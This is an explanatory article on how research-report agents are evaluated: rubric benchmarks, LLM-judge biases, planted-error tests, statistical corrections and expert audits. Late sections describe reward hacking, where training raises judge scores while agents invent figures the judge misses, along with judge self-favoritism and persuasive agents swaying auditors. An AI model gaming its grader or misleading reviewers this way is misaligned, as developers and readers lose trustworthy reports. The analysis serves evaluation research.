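On RACE, a report as good as the reference scores 50%. If the reference earns 8 points out of 10 and the agent's report earns 6, the agent scores 6/(6 + 8), or about 43%. A perfect report would score 10/(10 + 8), or about 56%, against the same reference. Although 49% looks like a failing grade, it therefore means the report is nearly as good as the reference.

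Google's agent came first with 48.9%, ahead of OpenAI's with 47.0%, but Google's agent also wrote the reference reports, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results. Sharma and colleagues object that such a method may be circular. Du and colleagues answer by comparing RACE with human experts on 50 tasks in Chinese. RACE's choice of the better of two reports matched the experts' choice 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. That is good evidence for the method in general, but it can't rule out a small bias toward Gemini that could explain the 1.9-point lead.

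The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Agreement with the experts fell to 66.6% without the reference report and to 68.3% when every task had the same criteria. It was still 71.1% without any weights. Developers may therefore gain more from finding the right criteria than from adjusting the weights, at least when no single error would ruin the report.

The reference reports date from April 2025, and newer agents have scored higher. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a score of 58.0% for their agent, DuMate-DeepResearch. If the reference reports were unchanged, the grader gave the agent's reports about 38% more points than the reference reports.

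### Taking criteria from expert reports

*RubricAtlas*, from October 2026, derives its criteria from questions that experts repeatedly answer. Its developers used language models to analyze 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions and sort them into 99 types of research. For example, experts writing about oil and gas producers often address what gives a company an advantage over its competitors and whether that advantage will last. The criteria for this question include naming competitors and giving comparable figures for them. A report that compares the company only with an industry average gets no credit for that comparison.

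On average, a single expert report covered only about half of the questions for its type, so a rubric based on one model report would turn one analyst's choices into the standard. To measure the effect, the researchers graded the same agents using only the questions found in the report each task was based on. Scores rose by an average of 10.5 points, and about nine of the 45 possible pairs among the ten agents swapped order in the ranking. Questions from ten reports covered 96% of the full set and gave almost the same ranking. A developer writing a rubric for subsidy comparisons would therefore benefit from reading about ten good ones first.

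*RubricAtlas* gives deeper questions, which only a minority of expert reports address, twice as much weight as common ones. Agents scored lower on these deeper questions. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best total score, got 67.1% on the common questions and 54.2% on the deeper ones.

This approach has two weaknesses. Experts may all include a customary analysis that the reader doesn't need, or all omit one that the reader needs. The score also measures only completeness, so a report can earn full marks for comparing a company with its competitors even if the comparison is wrong.

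The researchers checked the quality of the arguments separately, using ten general rules about facts, evidence and reasoning. Two language models applied the rules, but their median agreement was only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for completeness. The researchers therefore left the rules out of the score.

### Building criteria from Wikipedia

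Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) generate criteria on a much larger scale in *DRBench Pro*. They start from a Wikipedia article and follow its links for up to three steps. Each link they keep becomes a criterion, which a report satisfies if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. An article on heat pumps might lead to refrigerants, then to a treaty that restricts some of them, and then to the countries that signed it. The benchmark has 144 tasks, with an average of about 306 criteria each. The agent sees only a general research request.

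The links form a tree, so the researchers can measure two kinds of coverage. Breadth is how well a report covers the main directions, such as refrigerants or electricity prices, and depth is how far it follows chains of related facts within them. The overall score for a task is the geometric mean:

overall coverage = √(breadth × depth).

A report with 80% breadth and 20% depth scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, while one with 50% for both scores 50%.

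Three experts rated the overall quality of 72 reports. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the benchmark's overall score (rank correlation 0.83) than with a simple count of satisfied criteria (0.60). A fact's position in the tree evidently provides information about quality that a flat checklist leaves out.

The choice of model for building the tests also seems to bias the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 selected the links and wrote the requests and criteria, and Claude Opus 5 came first, with 57.0% to Grok 4.5's 51.0%. Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, build a second version of the benchmark and tested four agents on ten tasks from each version. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points on the original tasks to 2.6 on Kimi's. Ten tasks are too few to measure the bias precisely.

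A link on Wikipedia also doesn't show what a particular reader needs. A report for the housing office could gain points for including the history of a refrigerant treaty, even though the office would have little use for it.

### What do the newest scores mean?

These are the best scores for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Source of the criteria | Best score | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | People | 67.7% | Gemini Deep Research, 2025 |
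| Mind2Web 2 | Language model, with human revision | 54% | OpenAI Deep Research, 2025 |
| RACE | Language model | 58.0% | DuMate-DeepResearch, 2026 |
| RubricAtlas | Expert reports | 59.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 |
| DRBench Pro | Wikipedia | 57.0% | Claude Opus 5, 2026 |
| DRACO | Experts, with help from a language model | 86.4% | Claude Mythos 5, 2026 |

Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared. A score of 58% on RACE means an agent did better than the reference reports, while 57% on DRBench Pro means it left out much of what the criteria covered. The scores in the first two rows are also a year or more old, so they understate what current agents can do.

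The DRACO figures need particular care because Perplexity tested its own agent, which came first with 70.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 59.8% and Google's agent with 59.0%. The company had an obvious interest in this result, though two of its decisions made the test harder for its agent. It chose requests where users had been unhappy with Perplexity's answer, and it sent tasks back for revision if its agent scored above 90%, which happened with about 45% of them. On the other hand, it compared its current product, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with OpenAI research models from June 2025.

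The choice of grader also changed the scores. The same Claude Opus 4.6 reports scored 42.7% when graded by GPT-5.2, 59.8% by Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perplexity's agent came first with all three graders. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic ran the test that gave Claude Mythos 5 a score of 86.4%, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, so that score can't be compared directly with Perplexity's 70.5%, which came from Gemini 3 Pro. A fair comparison would need one grader for both agents, preferably from a company that made neither.

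### Do longer reports score higher?

Among reports by the same agent, longer ones tend to satisfy more criteria. In ResearchRubrics, the correlation between length and score was between 0.24 and 0.28 for the Google and OpenAI agents, so length accounts for 6% to 8% of the variation in their scores. In *RubricAtlas*, a report twice as long as another scored about 4 or 6 points more, depending on the grader.

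Longer reports may deserve higher scores, since they have room for more of the required content. *RubricAtlas* tested whether length alone raises scores by lengthening 30 reports by 40%. In one version the added text was about an unrelated subject, and in the other it repeated existing paragraphs. Neither version raised scores by a detectable amount, although with so few reports the test could only rule out an increase of more than about 3 points. Deleting the passages that answered one question cut the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one grader, while scores for unrelated questions barely changed.

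So the graders mostly seem to respond to content. But the researchers didn't test padding that stays on topic but adds nothing, which is the kind readers of AI reports are most likely to see.

Length matters less in comparisons between different agents. In the *Mind2Web 2* tests, Gemini's answers averaged 3,357 words and OpenAI's 559, yet OpenAI's scored higher. Those tasks require specific items, so additional background doesn't raise the score.

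A coverage score, even an accurate one, ignores how long the report takes to read. In the ResearchRubrics tests, Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words and Perplexity's about 1,800. An official with half an hour might prefer the shorter report, although it satisfies fewer criteria. Developers can add a criterion that deducts points for irrelevant or wordy passages, as some ResearchRubrics writers did, or list the report's length next to its score.

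### How wording affects the verdicts

A good criterion leads different graders to the same verdict. Sharma and colleagues tested this by comparing three language models' verdicts with those of nine human annotators on 303 reports. They measured agreement as the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. It was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when they counted "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied".

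Part of that improvement occurs because two graders are more likely to agree by chance when they have fewer options. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three options and 0.5 with two. Still, Huang and colleagues also found that agreement for their best grader was higher with two verdicts (0.89) than with three (0.81). A developer who wants to keep partial credit can split the criterion. For example, "Discusses the wiring and its cost" could become one criterion for mentioning the wiring and another for giving its cost.

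Including short examples in the criteria raised agreement between people and the language model by 1 to 4 percentage points. For instance, a criterion might require the report to mention additional costs "(e.g., wiring, insulation, permits)".

Having a language model rewrite the criteria with more detail and examples did much more harm. When Sharma and colleagues tried this, agreement with human verdicts fell by 15 to 22 points. When there were two possible verdicts, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, not far above random guessing. The researchers suggest that rewriting changed the criteria's meaning or emphasis. If people had judged the reports against the original wording, as the set-up suggests, they and the model were in effect applying different criteria.

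The experiment doesn't rule out using language models to help write a rubric. In *DRACO*, experts spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting each rubric with a model, and other experts then reviewed it. The danger is letting a model rewrite finished criteria without anyone checking that they still mean the same thing.

### What nobody thought to include

A rubric gives points only for what its writers anticipated. Suppose an agent finds that Northport will close its grant program in the summer because the money has run out. This could be the most important fact in the report for the housing office, but it earns no points if no criterion covers the programs' future. A report that recommends Northport without mentioning the closure could get the same score.

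Negative criteria have the same limit. A rubric writer can penalize the errors that agents usually make, but a report often loses no points for an unexpected error, such as the fabricated evidence in *When Rubrics Fail*. Developers can add a separate check, such as ClaimProbe, for sourcing errors.

Developers can find some of the gaps in a rubric by having someone who knows the subject read a few reports without it and write down what is good or bad about them. Any important point that the rubric doesn't cover may need a new criterion. If developers add one, they have to grade the earlier reports again, because scores from the old and new rubrics aren't comparable.

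The gaps matter more when developers also use the rubric to train an agent. In training, the agent produces many reports and the software reinforces whatever scores well, including habits that satisfy the grader without improving the report. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, described in September 2026 how the grader's scores can keep rising while the true quality falls. Developers should therefore test the agent on a separate set of criteria that they didn't use in training. Scale Labs also proposed a remedy adapted from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training.

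## How well do language models grade research reports?

Most of the checks described so far use an LLM judge for at least part of the grading, so the judge's mistakes affect their scores. Developers therefore test the judge too, a practice called meta-evaluation.

### What developers ask a judge to do

A judge can score a single report, choose the better of two, or give a separate verdict on each criterion of a rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped to establish the method, compares the first two. Single scores may miss subtle differences between reports, and they can shift when the developer changes the judge model. Choices between two reports are more stable, but the number of pairs on one task grows quickly, from 10 for 5 agents to 190 for 20. A choice also doesn't show whether the better report is good, because both may be bad.

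A language model has a narrower task when it judges each criterion separately. In ResearchRubrics, model judges agreed fairly well with people when the models could only answer yes or no, but the result depends on having the right criteria.

Most judges grade only the text they receive. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that also run their own checks, such as searching for evidence. These judges can make the same kinds of mistakes as research agents. For example, the checking agent that Huang and colleagues built for *DeepFact* sometimes misses or misreads key evidence.

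### Order, length and favoritism

Early LLM judges often preferred whichever answer came first. Developers usually correct for this by asking the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge picks the report shown first both times, the developer records a tie.

Bias from the order of the answers seems to have become small. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on 400 comparisons of short chatbot answers. On a scale where 0 means no bias, the effect of order was at most 0.04, while the effect of style ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), Claude slightly preferred concise ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Switching from a Gemini judge to a Claude judge could therefore change which agent wins, even if the reports stayed the same.

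When one answer was cut off, all five judges chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they weren't simply counting words. Longer answers are sometimes better, and removing a judge's preference for length can therefore make its judgments worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried removing it on machine-written summaries where people also tended to prefer the longer ones. The share of the best summaries recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

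Stronger models resist some biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was still highly susceptible to several. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 0.95 on three of seven biases without special instructions: a preference for answers that others are said to like, for confident wording and for certain formatting. Asking a judge to check its verdict for a named bias and then grade again usually helped and rarely made the verdict worse. But this only works for biases that the developer has thought of.

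Judges may also favor their own writing, or that of similar models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found models rated their own output more favorably than other models' output. Those models are now old, and it is unclear how strong the effect is in current ones. In the DRACO tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded reports by Claude Opus 4.6 far more generously than GPT-5.2 did. This could reflect favoritism, or Sonnet 4.5 may be more lenient with every agent's reports.

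A developer can distinguish leniency from favoritism by comparing the gap between two agents under each judge. Suppose one company's judge gives its own agent 70 and a rival's agent 60, while the rival's judge gives them 45 and 50. The first judge is more lenient toward both agents, but leniency alone wouldn't explain why the first agent is 10 points ahead under one judge and 5 points behind under the other. Either at least one judge favors its own company's agent, or the two judges score for different qualities.

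### Planting errors for the judge to find

A direct way to test a judge is to put a known error in a report and see whether the score falls. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with 472 errors: 140 in an agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools such as search, and 200 in finished reports.

Each pair consisted of a transcript or report from an existing research agent and a copy in which a language model had rewritten only one step or passage to introduce a single error. Two people with graduate-level training in language technology checked every pair. They confirmed that the altered version contained the error, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major fault.

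The planted errors differ greatly in importance. In a report on crops, the editing model changed "selenate" to "selenite", which is a different compound. In another report it swapped two citation numbers, so each claim pointed to the other's source. A third edit only changed "admits" to "admit". In the transcripts, the agent might repeat a failed search, leave one of the user's conditions out of a query, or cite a page that doesn't support the claim.

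The judge scored the original and the altered version separately, and it succeeded only if the original got the higher score. These are the results for six of the 14 judges:

| Judge | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors | Report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
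| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. Because a tie counted as a miss, a judge that chose a whole number from 1 to 5 at random would score 40%, not 50%, and one that gave everything 4 out of 5 would score 0%. Qwen3-32B scored zero on 140 reasoning errors, almost certainly because it gave the same score to both items in most pairs, since a judge that guessed would have been right sometimes.

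Some of those ties are reasonable, since a long report with one grammatical mistake may deserve the same 4 out of 5 as the original. But an agent could also start confusing chemical compounds without its score going down, and a developer who relies on such scores might not notice.

Detection also depended on the kind of error. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool. The hardest tool-use errors to catch were claims that the retrieved pages didn't support, which matter much more to the housing office than a wrong choice of tool. Even the best judge for these, Claude Opus 4.7, caught only 28 of 54.

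Models detected more errors when they scored only the altered step or passage and its original, using the same kind of rubric as before. GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for reasoning errors and from 38.0% to 55.3% for report errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4% for reasoning errors and from 32.5% to 56.9% for report errors. Across all the models and settings compared, the gain was often between 15 and 30 points, though it was as small as 3.

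In real use, nobody knows in advance which piece contains the error, so a developer would have to judge every piece. That costs more and gives the judge more chances to mark down sound passages. Some errors are visible only in the full report or transcript. A paragraph about the design of school computer systems can read well on its own, and only someone who knows that the user asked about government policy will see that it is off topic. Wang and colleagues found that judges detected this kind of drift better when they read the full report. Judges also did better with the full transcript when an agent had summarized its findings without noticing what was missing.

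Rubrics helped every model in this comparison detect errors in reports. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pieces, its detection rate rose from 23.2% without a rubric to 56.9% with one. Rubrics had mixed effects on judging transcripts, and weaker judges sometimes did worse with them. Asking judges to reason before scoring mainly helped strong judges grading reports with a rubric.

Some systems write several reports and have a judge choose the best. To imitate this, the researchers gave judges the original along with four to seven altered versions. This task is harder because the original has to outscore every alternative, and accuracy fell, especially for transcripts.

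The newest judges in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have come out since, so the results probably understate what the best judges can do now. But a newer model isn't always a better judge. GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, detected 43.5% of the report errors, more than any of those three. A developer who changes judges should repeat the test with the new one.

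### Does agreement with experts show that a judge works?

Planted errors show what a judge misses, but not whether it ranks reports as readers would. To test that, developers usually compare the judge's scores with human ratings. For example, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 200 reports from *DeepResearch Bench* that people had already graded.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) from the Allen Institute for AI examined how much such a comparison proves. They used a benchmark of computer-science questions, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each report on coverage, relevance, citation precision and citation recall.

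Five experts read sets of three reports and ranked them by their own preference, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. This produced 600 comparisons between pairs of reports. Two experts gave the same answer (first better, second better or tie) in 55.0% of cases, and the judge matched the experts almost as often, in 51.6%. Much of the disagreement was over ties. When the researchers gave half credit if only one expert had called a tie, agreement between experts rose to 82.9%.

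The judge and the experts agreed more on systems' average scores than on single reports. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.40 for the six systems' average scores and 0.25 for individual pairs of reports. Excluding one system, Elicit, raised the correlation for averages to 0.70. Experts tended to rank Elicit's reports lower than the judge did, perhaps because the researchers had reformatted those reports. The correlation is only a rough guide because a single system can change it that much.

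Overall preferences also proved to be a poor test of the individual scores. In a second experiment, four experts graded each quality separately as well as ranking the reports. The table shows how often the judge's score for a quality agreed with each kind of human verdict:

| Judge's score for | Agreement with overall preference | Agreement with experts' rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
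| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% |

A developer who had only the experts' overall preferences would have concluded that the coverage score was nearly useless. But the experts also considered other qualities, and each gave them different weight. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage, while another cared more about whether the citations supported the claims.

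The experts and the judge disagreed about citations partly because they had checked different claims. When they checked the same claims, agreement rose to 69% for citation recall and 75% for citation precision. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts.

Hwang and colleagues also asked experts to write questions about their own research and grade the answers. The LLM judge's overall score agreed with the experts' preferences in 57.3% of pairs, compared with 65.0% when experts had picked existing questions in or near their field. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge grades more like a general researcher than a specialist. That is plausible, but the figures come from 75 and 60 pairs, so the gap of about 8 points could easily be chance.

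Changing the judge model made little difference to overall agreement, which stayed between 51.5% and 57.1% across six models. The choice of systems to compare mattered more, because both people and judge models find it easier to rank reports that clearly differ in quality. The higher agreement that Du and colleagues reported for RACE therefore doesn't show that their judge is better than this one.

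The study suggests that a judge's average scores can help the housing office choose between agents whose quality clearly differs. The scores are much weaker evidence of whether the particular report the office has received is good.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If a developer knows how often a judge is wrong, simple algebra can correct the score. Suppose a judge passes 70% of an agent's reports. Experts grade a sample of the same reports and find that the judge passes 90% of the good ones and fails 60% of the bad ones. If *θ* is the true share of good reports, the 70% consists of good reports that passed and bad reports that slipped through:

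0.70 = 0.90*θ* + 0.40(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%.

Of every 100 reports, 60 are good and 54 of those pass, while 16 of the 40 bad ones also pass, which makes 70.

Researchers published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that raw pass rates are too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones. With the judge above, an agent whose reports are good 30% of the time has a pass rate of 55%, and one whose reports are good 90% of the time has a pass rate of 85%, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 30. The raw pass rate is correct only for an agent whose reports are good 80% of the time.

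The corrected figure is uncertain because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. If the judge grades 1,000 reports, and its error rates are estimated from 50 reports that experts graded as good and 50 they graded as bad, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 77%. Having the judge grade more reports hardly narrows this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of expert grades.

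*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of 65,704 pairs of comments, where each pair came from different reviewers of the same scientific paper. GPT-5.4 decided whether the two comments were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labeled, it correctly identified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. With a judge that accurate, the correction is small and fairly stable.

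The correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely distinguish good reports from bad ones. If a judge passes 90% of good reports and fails only 15% of bad ones, the correction's denominator is 0.05, so a one-point change in the pass rate moves the corrected score by 20 points. The correction also assumes that the expert labels are right. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study often disagreed, so the share of reports counted as good may depend on which expert labeled them.

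The most dangerous case is a comparison between agents for which the judge has different error rates. Suppose a second agent's reports are also good 60% of the time, but it writes so smoothly that the judge fails only 30% of its bad reports. Its pass rate is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 82%. If the developer corrects this with the first agent's error rates, the result is

(0.82 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 84%.

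Two equally good agents were 12 points apart before the correction, and now they are 24 points apart.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. Two judges graded answers to biology exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind Qwen with one judge and 11.5 with the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked statistically significant. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

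These were short answers, and judges may behave differently with long reports. The remedy in either case is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each agent and compare them before trusting a correction. With two agents, this doubles the number of expert labels needed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets the error rates vary between groups of outputs.

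### How many expert grades can a judge replace?

Another correction uses experts' grades for the agent being tested, so it doesn't assume that the judge has the same error rates for every agent. Suppose a judge passes 70% of an agent's 10,000 reports. Experts grade a random sample of 100 of them and pass 63, while the judge passes 74. The judge's pass rate is 11 points too high on this sample, so the developer subtracts 11 from 70 and estimates that 59% of the reports are good.

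Dorner and colleagues worked out how many expert grades such methods can save. The answer depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each expert grade is worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

grades without a judge. For the judge in the earlier example, which passes 90% of good reports and fails 60% of bad ones, *ρ*² is about 0.29 and the factor is 1.4. An evaluation that would have needed 140 expert grades now needs 100.

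Their main result limits the factor when the agent is better than the judge. Suppose the judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the agent's work is good. Then *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5, so the factor can't exceed 2. If the judge agrees with experts on 80% of reports and 85% of the agent's reports are good, a developer who would have needed 400 expert grades still needs at least 200. In tests with models from 2024, the factor exceeded 2 only when strong judges graded weaker models, and it was often much smaller. The limit is a mathematical result, so it applies to newer models too.

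A judge with a high rate of agreement can still rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades agents by whether their answers match its own. Two agents also get those 80 right. The first gets 5 of the other 20 right, for a true score of 85, and the second gets 15 right, for a true score of 95. Because the judge has the wrong answer to all 20, it marks the agents' right answers to them as wrong and their wrong answers as right. It gives the first agent 95 and the second 85, which reverses the ranking.

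The factor-of-two limit assumes that judging the work is about as hard as doing it, so it doesn't apply to every kind of grading. Deciding whether a page supports one sentence is much easier than writing the report, so a judge could replace a larger share of the expert work when checking citations than when rating overall quality. The proof also assumes that experts grade a random sample. More careful sampling may help somewhat, although in Dorner and colleagues' tests the gain from adding a judge still rarely exceeded a factor of two for the strongest models.

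### Training an agent to please the judge

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train research agents. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with eight billion parameters, on about 9,000 research requests that came with rubrics. The model wrote several reports for each request, and another language model scored them from 0 to 4 on every criterion. These scores determined 50% of the training reward, citations and formatting 20% each, and sufficient searching 10%.

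When training gives a single reward for the whole run, a high-scoring final report reinforces every step that led to it, including pointless searches. To address this, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, had a judge also reward each step that found new evidence for a criterion. Training raised their eight-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 37.6 to 61.7. Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model, scored 60.2 with the same tools.

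Some of that improvement is probably real. Three of the four benchmarks differed from the training tasks, and on ResearchRubrics, where people wrote the criteria, the score rose from 33.0 to 50.3. But language models graded all four, so scores would also have risen on every benchmark if the agent had learned a way of writing that such models generally score highly.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive the judge. Suppose an invented figure adds 0.2 to a report's reward by helping it satisfy a criterion, and the judge subtracts 0.4 if it detects the invention. If the judge detects 30% of inventions, each one adds 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the reward on average, so training makes the agent invent more figures. The judge has to detect more than half of them for inventions to lower the average reward. In *Time to REFLECT*, most judges detected fewer than half of the errors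 planted in reports. The grader in *When Rubrics Fail* missed nearly all fabricated evidence until a criterion named that error.

Training an agent on a judge's grades favors the errors that the judge misses, so error rates measured before training won't properly correct the judge's grades afterward. Suppose 60% of the agent's reports are good both before and after training, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones both times. If the judge failed 60% of the bad reports before training but fails only 20% afterward, the pass rate rises from 70% to 86%. Corrected with the old error rates, the estimated share of good reports rises from 60% to 92%, although the reports are no better. To detect this, the developer needs experts to grade a new sample of reports from the trained agent.

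## What do human reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

When developers correct an LLM judge's scores, they treat human grades as the truth, so mistakes in those grades carry over into the corrected scores. Human grades measure different things depending on the task. Experts who check a claim judge whether it is true, while readers who choose between two answers show which one they prefer. Users who rate a report or complain about it report problems they noticed and thought worth mentioning.

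These kinds of feedback can conflict. Suppose the heat-pump report gives Eastvale's old loan limit in a clear, well-organized table. An expert who looks up the limit will mark it wrong. A reader may still prefer the report to a plainer one, and the official who ordered it may give it five stars, because neither knows the limit has changed.

### Comparing answers with the help of quotations

An early way to make human grading easier was to show graders the evidence with each answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum. The models saved quotations from the pages they read, and contractors used these quotations to compare two answers to the same question.

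In the full procedure, the contractors rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the quotations supported each claim, and then chose the more useful answer. Usually only the final choice was required. A comparison took about ten minutes, and two contractors agreed 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement if only one of them called a tie. They preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser in 56% of comparisons. In a separate test without citations, the model's answers beat the forum's highest-voted ones 69% of the time.

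The contractors didn't have to do any research. This made their verdicts faster and more consistent, but they judged whether the quotations supported an answer, not whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues warned that this rewards a model for choosing quotations that people find convincing, even if those quotations don't reflect the evidence fairly. They also found that contractors had trouble spotting subtle fabrications.

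### Experts checking claims in their own fields

An expert who can search for other evidence should do better. *DeepFact*, a March 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues, tested this with PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each specialist wrote six research questions on subjects they had published on. Research agents answered the questions, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. Huang's team then selected 40 claims from each report, favoring those central to it or flagged as doubtful by an automatic checker.

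About a quarter of the claims the experts checked were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were sentences from real reports that the researchers had altered, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The rest were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The experts got only 60.8% of the hidden tests right, even though they knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

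The test set had 143 hidden claims, and 120 of them contained a planted error. The experts scored 60.8%, which means they judged 87 claims correctly and 56 incorrectly. They would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim. They accepted between 33 and 56 of the false claims, or between just over a quarter and nearly half, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they wrongly rejected.

Ordinary claims are false less often than the planted ones. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported, so the experts' 60.8% accuracy isn't what to expect on a typical report. Still, the result shows that experts can miss many errors in their own subjects, so a clean spot check by an expert is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

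Checking a report is hard because it can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult one can take hours to check. In a pilot study, reviewers' attention declined as they worked through a report. A reviewer who specialized in one branch of language-model research was also slower and made more errors when checking a report on another branch.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then changed the experts' task. Under their procedure, audit-then-score, an agent gives a verdict on every claim and must submit evidence and reasons whenever it disagrees with the current label. An auditor compares the agent's case with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger. The developer then scores the agent using the revised labels.

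The same experts served as auditors for three increasingly capable agents:

| Round | Agent that challenged the labels | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 2 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 85% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 4 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

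The three audits together took about half as much time as the first round. Developers could shorten the audits by checking only some of the disputes. When the researchers simulated auditing a random 75% of the disputes in each round, the final accuracy was 89.5%.

Amazon's article about the project, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, explains why auditing is easier. An expert who starts with nothing has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can focus on comparing two concrete cases. Suppose an official finds Eastvale's old page, marks the €10,000 limit as correct and has no reason to keep looking. If an agent then produces the city's notice from the spring, the official only has to open both pages and see which is newer.

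Other things may have contributed to the improvement. The experts saw the same claims several times, and some would probably have corrected a few mistakes on a second look without any help. Because most of the hidden claims were false, anything that made the experts more suspicious would also have raised their scores.

Developers can also use DeepFact-Eval, the agent in the last two rounds, to check reports. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarizes them. It then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries leave out, and either searches again or gives a verdict with reasons. With GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of the benchmark's claims correctly, compared with 69.1% for the best other research agent and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker.

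At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 25 claims would cost $29. Checking related claims in groups of ten would cut the cost to about $5, but accuracy falls to 76.3%. These figures may overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because the experts settled the final labels after reading its arguments. Huang and colleagues recognize that repeated audits can tune a benchmark to an agent's way of reasoning, and they plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

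### Can a persuasive model mislead the auditor?

An agent that argues well could also talk an expert out of a correct verdict. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report for the hidden claims match the first audit, and they correspond to these counts:

| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Expert's verdict after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
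| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

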